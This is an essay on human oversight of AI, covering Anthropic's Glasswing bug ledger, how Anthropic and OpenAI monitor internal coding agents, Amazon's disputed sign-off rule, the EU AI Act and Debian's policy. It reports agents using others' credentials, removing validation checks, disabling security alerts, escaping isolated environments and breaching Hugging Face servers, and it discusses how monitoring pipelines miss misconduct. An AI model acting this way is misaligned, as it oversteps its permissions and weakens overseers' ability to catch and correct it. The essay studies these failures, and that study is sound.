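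Mierczuk and colleagues tested models but not the people who approve their patches. Neither GitHub's figures nor Google DeepMind's include how many accepted fixes later proved wrong. The closest evidence comes from other fields, such as medicine, where the doctors sent faulty drafts to patients and the radiologists followed wrong ratings. An experiment on security fixes would give developers both sound and unsound patches for the same flaws and count how many of each they accept. It would also need a comparison group who write their own repairs, because people get these wrong too.

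### The backlog in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, so that they can repair their software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. It withholds the details until maintainers have had time to respond. Its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

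| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it. The largest number in the table therefore measures how much Claude produced, not how many flaws exist.

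VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, reviewed the ledger a week later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had sent to maintainers. Anthropic had not yet sent another 193. The remaining 2,073 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates or withdrawn.

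Most of Anthropic's reports went out without an outside check, and the dashboard warns that these may contain false positives. Some of the 4,866 may also have a patch already, so they should not all be treated as confirmed flaws that maintainers have neglected. The two counts nearly agree on the number of reports (217 and 4,866 add up to 5,083) but differ by a factor of three on repairs.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a finding counts as patched once a patch has landed after the report went out, even if the maintainer hasn't replied. The glossary doesn't define the ledger's "fixed" label, so the difference between 629 and 217 remains unexplained.

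The trend depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 new fixes since early September, while Claude produced almost 12,000 new findings. The dashboard keeps a separate, higher count. VulnCheck's earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), lists 421 findings as patched on the dashboard in September and 202 as fixed in the ledger. The dashboard's total had reached 629 by November, which means maintainers patched about 208 in those two months. That total was still only 12% of everything reported by then.

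Duplicates also add to maintainers' work. The ledger defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. It listed two in early September and more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck attributes the increase to delay, since other people may find and fix a flaw while Anthropic's report waits, but such cases don't fit the ledger's definition. Anthropic says that many of the duplicates had already gone to maintainers, and that it has stopped counting them as reports. Some maintainers must therefore have received reports of the same flaw more than once.

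### Anthropic's explanation

By May 2026, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three reasons for the low number. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public, and many reports were recent. Some projects repair flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing patches. Anthropic also conceded that its reports were adding to the work of maintainers who were already overloaded. Several had said they were short of capacity, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

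The first of these reasons explains less now than it did in May, because many of the early reports have passed their 90-day deadlines. But Anthropic has sent thousands more since then, and reports that nobody has validated have no deadline. The complaint about capacity has held up best, and it also applies to Anthropic, which says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't had time to report.

Anthropic responded by letting maintainers do more of the checking. In October it opened a free scanning service that sends findings, without human review, to projects that ask for them. Penetration testers, who are paid to find weaknesses in software by attacking it, assessed 97 serious findings from an early version. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and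 one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

The cURL developers, by contrast, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still to assess. cURL is only one project, and others had already searched its code heavily, so easy finds may have been rare. But the result fits the limits of Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy figure. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the figure covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that a maintainer won't fix as valid. Maintainers still have to spend time reading reports of both kinds.

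Severity ratings may not help maintainers much in deciding which reports to read first if most reports are rated urgent. Cornelißen cites figures from VulnCheck's review in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Companies seem to fix flaws faster in their own code. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with another Anthropic tool, which finds flaws and proposes fixes. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they didn't depend on volunteers or have to coordinate with anyone. They had also chosen to scan their code, and presumably had staff ready to deal with the results.

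Checking reports before sending them is slower but leaves maintainers less to do. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's small scanning project checks every finding and includes evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Anthropic is also giving $35 million in credits to a fund that supports patching flaws and automating that work, according to TNW (2026).

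### Whether a ready-made fix saves time

Suppose the agency has 100 real flaws and a developer needs an hour to repair each by hand. A tool suggests a fix for every one, and 60 of the fixes are right. Reviewing a suggestion takes 15 minutes, and a rejected one means an hour's work after all. A reviewer who catches every bad fix saves time if the share of good ones, p, satisfies

15 + (1 − p) × 60 < 60

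or p > 25%. So even a mediocre tool can save time for a careful reviewer. The table adds two less careful ones. The rates are invented, and the first row generously assumes that repairs by hand are always right.

| How the agency handles 100 flaws | Total time | Flaws left with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs all of them by hand | 100 hours | 0 |
| Reviews each fix for 15 minutes, catches all 40 bad ones | 65 hours | 0 |
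| Reviews each fix for 15 minutes, catches 20 | 45 hours | 20 |
| Reviews each fix for 5 minutes, catches 10 | 18 hours | 30 |

GitHub's 28-minute figure would look just as impressive if some of the fixes developers committed didn't work, because the developers who review a fix least carefully save the most time. The figure also covers only alerts for which the developer used the suggestion, and those were probably easier to repair than the rest.

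The calculation assumes that the flaws are real and that Ben would otherwise have to write the fixes himself. Neither assumption holds for a maintainer with a pile of unchecked reports. If a flaw doesn't exist, the maintainer has to read the suggested fix before closing the report, and a polished fix might make the false report more convincing. Even when the flaw is real, a suggested fix can waste time if it goes to the wrong person, as Meta found when it showed AI-written fixes to reviewers.

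A suggestion can also narrow what the reviewer considers, much as ChatGPT's comments seemed to draw developers to particular lines. Ben can guard against this by deciding what the repair must achieve before he opens the suggested fix. For the ticket files, he might write that no request may open a file outside the tickets folder. Deleting `../` doesn't obviously guarantee that, so he has reason to look for a way around it or ask an agent to. He can then turn any attack that works into a test, and the agency can keep the alert open until that test passes, even if the scanner no longer finds a problem.

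## Anthropic and OpenAI: how much of their agents' work people see

Anthropic and OpenAI use their own coding agents to write software, run experiments and help build their next models. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. People can't read everything so many agents do, so AI monitors read records of the work and flag the suspicious ones. Other AI systems then sort the flags and pass a few to people.

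Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) wrote *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* for Apollo Research, which had also tested Claude Code's classifier. The report gathers the companies' published figures on how little of their agents' work people see. It uses "handoff" to mean companies delegating AI research to agents until no person is involved. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. The company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, and about 50 reach a person.

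### Reading a change and reading a record

A reviewer reads a pull request before it takes effect, so they can stop it. A record (also called a transcript or trajectory) is a log of what an agent did, including the commands it ran and their results. A person usually reads it after the agent has finished.

A record can still reveal things that a pull request can't. Suppose Ana's agent looks for realistic data to test the invoice page, finds a colleague's password in an old file and uses it to log in to the live database. The pull request Ben receives contains only the faster code, so only the record shows that the agent used the password. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests in which AI auditors try to provoke models into misbehaving. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and removing validation checks that were in the way.

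The disadvantage is that the warning can come too late. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) covers an analysis in which researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI applied safety methods from aviation and nuclear power to AI companies' public descriptions of their procedures. OpenAI's monitor reviewed a coding session about 30 minutes later, and a risk score can arrive after someone has merged the code. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic almost always read the records selected for them within a week, but Ana's change could reach every customer in that time.

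Anthropic also has an online monitor that checks every action before an agent carries it out, as the classifier does for many actions in Claude Code. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that agents made, or at least 21,000.

People also still review code at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder. The 50 records a week therefore cover only one kind of human review, the safety review of flagged activity. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues write that people review less than 0.01% of "internal AI agent activity", which suggests more neglect than the figures establish. Their later phrase, "dedicated human safety review", is more accurate.

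### How 100,000 flags become 50

Fifty out of 100,000 flags is 0.05%. Pistillo and colleagues work out the share of all records from Anthropic's statement that its monitors flag one or two records in every thousand. At that rate, 100,000 flags a week would come from between 50 million and 100 million records.

| Each week on Anthropic's main platform | Records | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|
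| Produced by agents (inferred) | 50–100 million | 100% |
| Flagged by monitors | About 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Read by a person | About 50 | 0.00005–0.0001% |

A person therefore reads one record in every one to two million. The counts come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Mint report the same counts.

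Many of these records must be short. If 30,000 agents ran all week, each would have produced a record every three to six minutes, so an eight-hour task would produce 80 to 160 records. The share of tasks in which a person sees at least one record is therefore higher than the share of records a person sees, though still tiny.

The estimate for OpenAI is less certain. Pistillo and colleagues infer from what the company published in March 2026 that its system escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding records for review, at least ten times Anthropic's share. But the two companies may divide their agents' work into records differently, and OpenAI has changed its system since March. Testers from the nonprofit METR have looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company widened that monitoring after an incident in July exposed a gap.

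OpenAI's current system has four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the first is a set of small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. Internal coding traffic skips that layer and goes straight to the second, an AI reviewer that examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that, for sensitive work, a final automated step compares the record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

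Human review is the last step, but it can start quickly. In September a model in training used DNS, the internet's address system, to get online from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident, in which its agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own reconstruction. The company had strengthened the monitors because of that incident, so the replay is weaker evidence that they would catch kinds of failure nobody has seen yet.

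### What a low share leaves open

At this volume, people can review only a small share of the records. Spending one minute on each of 50 million records would take more than 830,000 hours a week, or about 21,000 people working full time. Even spending fifteen minutes on each of the 100,000 flagged records would take 625 full-time people. Many of those flags are probably false alarms, and paying people to read more of them would raise the share reviewed without improving safety much.

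Good and bad oversight can also produce the same share. Imagine two companies whose agents each produce 50 million records a week, 20 of which show serious misconduct. People at each company read 50 records. At the first, the monitors flag 19 of the 20 and pass all 19 to a person. At the second, they flag four and pass two of them to a person. Both companies would report that people read 0.0001% of the records.

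To compare them, an outsider would need to know how much each stage misses. Before a person can catch misconduct, the monitors have to cover the agent, flag the record and rank it high enough to pass on. Then the person has to recognise the problem. If those steps succeed 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time (again, invented rates), the chance of catching it is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48

More than half of the misconduct gets through, although no stage misses more than three cases in ten. Even if human readers caught every case they saw, the share caught would rise only to 68%, because the other 32% never reaches them.

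OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that its measurements depend on what they can detect. It sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the first layer to the next one. This can expose the first layer's mistakes, but not mistakes that both layers make. Having people read a random sample, as Meta could do with its unreviewed changes, would be almost useless for finding misconduct that appears in one in 2.5 million records.

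Some misses are likely to be systematic. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that when a company switches to a new model, its monitor still judges the new model by the old one's behaviour until someone updates the rules. Staff may also remove rules that have never flagged anything real, even though the behaviour a rule covers may just be rare. An agent can also interfere with monitoring by accident. When a user at OpenAI told an agent not to send Slack messages, it disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them.

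### Apollo's argument and the companies' reasons

Pistillo and colleagues point out that no company can yet guarantee that its agents have the goals it intended. They argue that an agent with unintended goals would be especially dangerous inside an AI company, because it could sabotage safety tests or influence the training of the next model. That model might then have the same unintended goals and be more capable of pursuing them.

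They think human control is weakening as this risk grows. People mainly see what AI systems select for them. The volume of work pushes reviewers either to approve things they haven't understood or to hand more of the review to AI. Once agents choose what to research, people may lose track of what the work is for as well as how the agents did it.

The effect of volume is the best supported of these claims, since output grew beyond what reviewers could check at the company with the doubling target. But letting AI select what people review doesn't always weaken control. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. A filter this effective helps people use their limited time better, as long as someone can find out when it fails.

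The claim about research goals is mostly a forecast. Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but people still supervise that work and approve the results. Pistillo and colleagues agree that people still set the overall direction and make the biggest decisions, but doubt that formal approval is enough. They cite a trial in which each person's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They don't give the rate for people without such an agent, so it isn't clear how many decisions the agents changed.

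The companies delegate so much mainly for speed, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents as a benefit of giving AI systems a growing share of the work. Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, so removing every wait could make a session up to five times as fast. Few companies would ignore such a gain while their competitors pursued it.

There are also safety reasons for the arrangement. An automated monitor can check an action within seconds, at any hour. Anthropic also designed its monitoring to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which someone reading a single record would be unlikely to notice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues that several layers of protection make the company less dependent on any one of them. The size of this benefit depends on whether the layers fail on different cases.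 If the reviewer and the investigating agent are similar models, a record that misleads one may well mislead the other.

### What Apollo wants companies to disclose

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report a miss rate. Testers would plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and count how many got past both the monitors and the people. Apollo has done this kind of test on AI monitors, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published one for the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has said it did not test its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. US clinical laboratories already face a similar requirement to process samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't, alongside samples from patients.

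A miss rate would show how often problems go uncaught, which the share of records people read can't show. Pistillo and colleagues describe human reviewers as the last defence against what the monitors miss, but people who read only flagged records never see those misses. Someone like Ben, who reads the code whether or not a monitor flagged the agent's behaviour, might catch them. The test should therefore include ordinary code reviewers and report the misses at each stage separately, so that a company knows whether to improve its monitors or its reviewers.

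Testing people who read only 50 records a week would also be slow. With ten planted records added each week, they would have to read 60 or skip ten real ones. After a month they would have judged only about 40 planted records, as few as in the ticket agency's test. Reviewers and AI models may behave differently when they suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to make detection look better than it is.

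Another proposed measure is the time from an agent's action to the repair of any damage. It is the sum of the waits for a flag, a person and a remedy. In the September case, the waits totalled nearly three hours. A government could take a sudden increase as a warning that reviewers were overwhelmed. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, people reading 50 a week would need 100 weeks to clear them.

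That example is too pessimistic. Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags a week, so another 5,000 would add only 5% before automated sorting. Reviewers could also stop a runaway agent after reading one record, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that people might work faster in an emergency. The greater danger may be that a second, unrelated problem waits while everyone deals with the first. A company could improve its times by flagging less, so the measure is useful only alongside a miss rate.

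Companies would list which major decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, they reserve for people, and report any of those that an agent made anyway. They would also plant flawed proposals and report how many the human decision-makers rejected.

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to turn these ideas into a reporting standard, with independent checks. Companies could report to the government in confidence or include the figures in the safety reports that state laws require. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers similarly suggest giving summary figures to the public and full data to a designated auditor.

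The companies have voluntarily started to give outsiders access. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will let Apollo examine flagged behaviours and records of when staff intervened. Apollo therefore has a working relationship with one of the companies it wants governments to scrutinise, and more demand for independent checks could bring it more work.

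Its case that voluntary access won't be enough in the long run rests partly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a plausible reason for hiding research methods, but a miss rate for human reviewers would help competitors very little.

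## Rules that require a human approver: Amazon and the EU AI Act

Rules about AI oversight more often require a human reviewer than evidence, such as a miss rate, that the reviewer catches problems. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon was introducing such a rule, which Amazon denied. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, but it doesn't apply yet and won't cover most code review.

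### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

The Financial Times story appeared on 10 March, the day Amazon's retail engineers met to discuss the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the story, quotes a briefing note for the meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that Amazon, which already had ordinary code review, would now require a senior engineer to sign off all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

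*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. During one of them, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. The Financial Times also reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

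The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, describes an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly told staff that the meeting would introduce senior sign-off. Amazon may have dropped the plan, or the newspaper may have misread it. Roytburg reports that CNBC obtained a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon could have added that friction and still truthfully denied having a rule about AI. Some later commentary still treats the rule as established, including Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, which recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers.

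### Would sign-off have stopped the incident?

Amazon hasn't described what its engineer did, so this example is invented. The wiki at Ana's ticket agency still says that anyone can safely restart the payment system during the day, though that stopped being true last year. Ana asks an AI assistant, which repeats the advice, and when she restarts the system, ticket sales stop.

A rule about AI-assisted changes might not apply here, because Ana wrote no code with AI and a restart may not count as a change. If it does count, review will catch the mistake only if she mentions that the idea came from an assistant and her senior colleague knows that the wiki is wrong. Someone who runs the payment system might know, but someone who checks Ana's plan against the same wiki page will think it's correct.

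So sign-off could have prevented Amazon's incident only if the right person happened to give it. Correcting the wiki would have been a more direct remedy, and Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. It also says its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. A technical limit on that spread works even when nobody notices the mistake.

Senior engineers would also have needed a lot of time for these reviews. If a department has 20 junior and mid-level engineers who each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week, about the rate at the company with the doubling target, reviewing all 200 at fifteen minutes each takes 50 hours. Four senior engineers would each spend 12.5 hours on this, almost a third of their working week. Their experience would probably help only partly, as it did for the radiologists.

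Making the rule depend on AI use also gives engineers in a hurry a reason not to mention that they used it. Where AI helps with nearly every change, the rule no longer identifies the changes that need a senior person's approval. "Controlled friction" avoids both problems because it depends on which part of the site a change affects.

Extra approval fits an earlier failure better. In December 2025 an outage affected Cost Explorer, a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Stack reports that a senior employee told the Financial Times about two recent outages in which engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. AWS blamed the December outage on an engineer's account that had broader permissions than expected, and said the problem was access control rather than AI. It still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A second person might well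 have asked why the account needed such broad permissions. But The Stack points out that AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act puts its main obligations on "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as those on medical devices or lifts. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, policing and migration. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption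 doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must enable the overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
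- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. It doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect, so a company could comply with a system that acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

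The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the consequences, including how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but the deployer controls the working conditions that reduce or worsen the bias. Awareness may also achieve little, since it reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's experiment.

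The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, but the article sets no workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams in practice point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Such a chart doesn't show whether an overseer has enough time for each case.

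Article 14 is not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone it, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products and their safety components. Systems already on the market by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

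Ben's queue at the ticket agency falls outside Article 14. Annex III doesn't list programming in general, and the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* makes the intended purpose specified by the provider central to the classification. If the agency bought software to rank job applicants, the software would probably be high-risk, and the manager reading the rankings would need the five abilities. If Ana's coding agent then edited that software, Article 14 would still cover how people oversee the rankings, but it wouldn't determine who has to approve the pull request.

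### Rules about reviewing changes

Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, has a rule that does apply to code. *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that a debate early in the year faded without a decision. In August, Debian's developers voted on eight proposals, which its *General Resolution* (2026) sets out in full. One would have banned AI-assisted contributions, partly because reviewing them strains volunteers and can burn them out. It needed three votes in favour for every vote against, but got 144 in favour and 257 against.

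Debian's winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors must understand, review and test what the AI produces, and they remain responsible for it. Uploading AI output "without appropriate human review" goes against Debian's established practices. Anyone planning a large automated change, such as one affecting many software packages, should first seek agreement from the project. A person must oversee the process and answer for the result.

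The resolution requires contributors to review their own changes but doesn't require a second reviewer. It is therefore weaker than the rule that Newman and colleagues attribute to both Debian and OWASP, which requires human review of every pull request. Like the self-review that Microsoft's reviewers favoured, it works only if contributors check their changes carefully.

Debian also encourages contributors to disclose their use of AI but doesn't require it. A rival proposal that asked for disclosure of substantial AI use lost to the winning proposal by 148 votes to 203. According to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, maintainers therefore can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a proposed change. That makes it harder to give AI-generated changes extra scrutiny, although contributors also have no reason to hide their use of AI.

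Auditors have an older principle that requires a second person, called separation of duties. The employee who requests a payment shouldn't also approve it, so that one person acting alone can't put through a fraud or a mistake. In software, this means the author of a change can't approve it. GitHub follows the same logic when it doesn't count Ana's approval of her own agent's pull request.

Coding agents make it easier to satisfy this principle in form only. If Ana tells one agent to write a change and another to approve it, the record shows two accounts, but she controls both. An organisation that relies on separation of duties therefore has to count the people who can independently reject a change. If only the agent's user has reviewed its pull request, the change has had one check, however many accounts appear on it.

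### The case for a named approver

When a named person approves a change, others can ask that person about it. If the change lets a customer open a stranger's invoice, the agency can ask Ben what he checked and why he thought it was safe. An AI reviewer can also produce an explanation, but it can't be fired or owe the customer an apology. Debian's resolution makes one identifiable contributor responsible for each contribution, and using an AI tool doesn't reduce that responsibility.

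A formal approval requirement can also protect a reviewer who refuses a change. The change waits until the reviewer is satisfied, so the reviewer doesn't have to persuade a colleague with a deadline to delay it, and nobody has to treat the objection as a personal quarrel. This matters most for junior reviewers, who otherwise have little power over a senior author.

People may take more care when they will have to answer for the result. Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake and did poorly, which fits this idea, but the experiment didn't compare them with people who had something at stake. Accountability could also make an approver defensive. If the agency blames Ben for every failure and never thanks him for speed, he has a reason to delay harmless changes or ask for revisions he doesn't need.

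Naming Ben as the approver of a change doesn't by itself provide all these benefits. Naming him costs nothing, but letting him refuse changes delays work, and giving him time to read them costs salary. A business under pressure may well name him without giving him that time or the power to refuse.

### When the approver takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator, who has responsibility but little control, can take the blame when a technology fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

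Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't help because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

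The operators could not read the water level in a crucial tank directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known about the blockages for weeks and kept the reactor running. Yet a front-page headline two weeks later blamed the accident primarily on human error, and a presidential commission wrote that it would have been minor "except for human failures".

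The operators' actions did make the accident worse, but Elish objects to treating those actions as the whole explanation. Ben is in a similar position if he had only nine minutes for the change to the invoice page. He approved the change, but the agency decided how many changes he would get and what he could see.

Amazon's statement describes the incident as an engineering team's "user error", which directs attention to the person who followed the advice. But it also faults Amazon's own systems for letting the error spread, the sort of wider cause that Elish says people overlook. If the reported rule had existed, Amazon could also have blamed the senior engineer who signed off.

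One reply to Elish is that approvers should have more control, since removing them would leave the same bad design with nobody watching it. The commission on Three Mile Island recommended better attention to how control rooms present information. Article 14 similarly makes effective oversight a design requirement. A provider whose interface hides information the overseer needs would find it harder to put all the blame on the overseer. Article 14 would be less help to overseers who have a good interface but an impossible workload.

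Green (2021), a professor of public policy, makes a broader objection after examining 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies require. Green argues that promising it still makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, and lets the vendor and the agency blame the official who was supposed to catch the harm. Green later warned that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

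Whether a weak human check is better than none depends on what the government would have done without the rule requiring it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefits office decides 10,000 applications a year and its staff wrongly refuse 300 people. An algorithm would wrongly refuse 500, and an official overseeing it would catch 20% of those mistakes, leaving 400. If the office would have used the algorithm anyway, the official prevents 100 wrongful refusals a year. But if the office adopted the algorithm only because the official's oversight made it seem safe, wrongful refusals rise from 300 to 400.

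The overseen algorithm matches the original staff when the official's detection rate, d, satisfies

500 × (1 − d) = 300

or d = 40%. A policy that merely requires an official to be present gives the office no reason to find out whether the rate is 20% or 60%.

Green proposes instead that institutions justify using an algorithm before they rely on a person to oversee it. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it was approved. The AI Act takes a small step toward this by requiring public authorities to register their use of certain high-risk systems, but registration doesn't give the public a vote on that use.

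This would be slow, and elected bodies have limited review capacity. A council with fifty proposals and a short meeting could rubber-stamp them as easily as Ben could approve fifty pull requests. The evidence could also go out of date when the vendor changes the model or the caseload doubles, so approval would need to expire or depend on repeated tests. Still, a council would make far fewer decisions than the officials, because it would judge each system once rather than every case. It could also decide that a use is unacceptable however high the officials' detection rate is.

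Green wrote about governments, and a ticket agency wouldn't hold a public vote on how it reviews code, but a company could still require evidence that a review rule works. Before making senior engineers spend a third of their week approving changes, it could try the rule in a few randomly chosen teams, plant errors in the changes those engineers review, and compare what they catch with what ordinary review catches in other teams.
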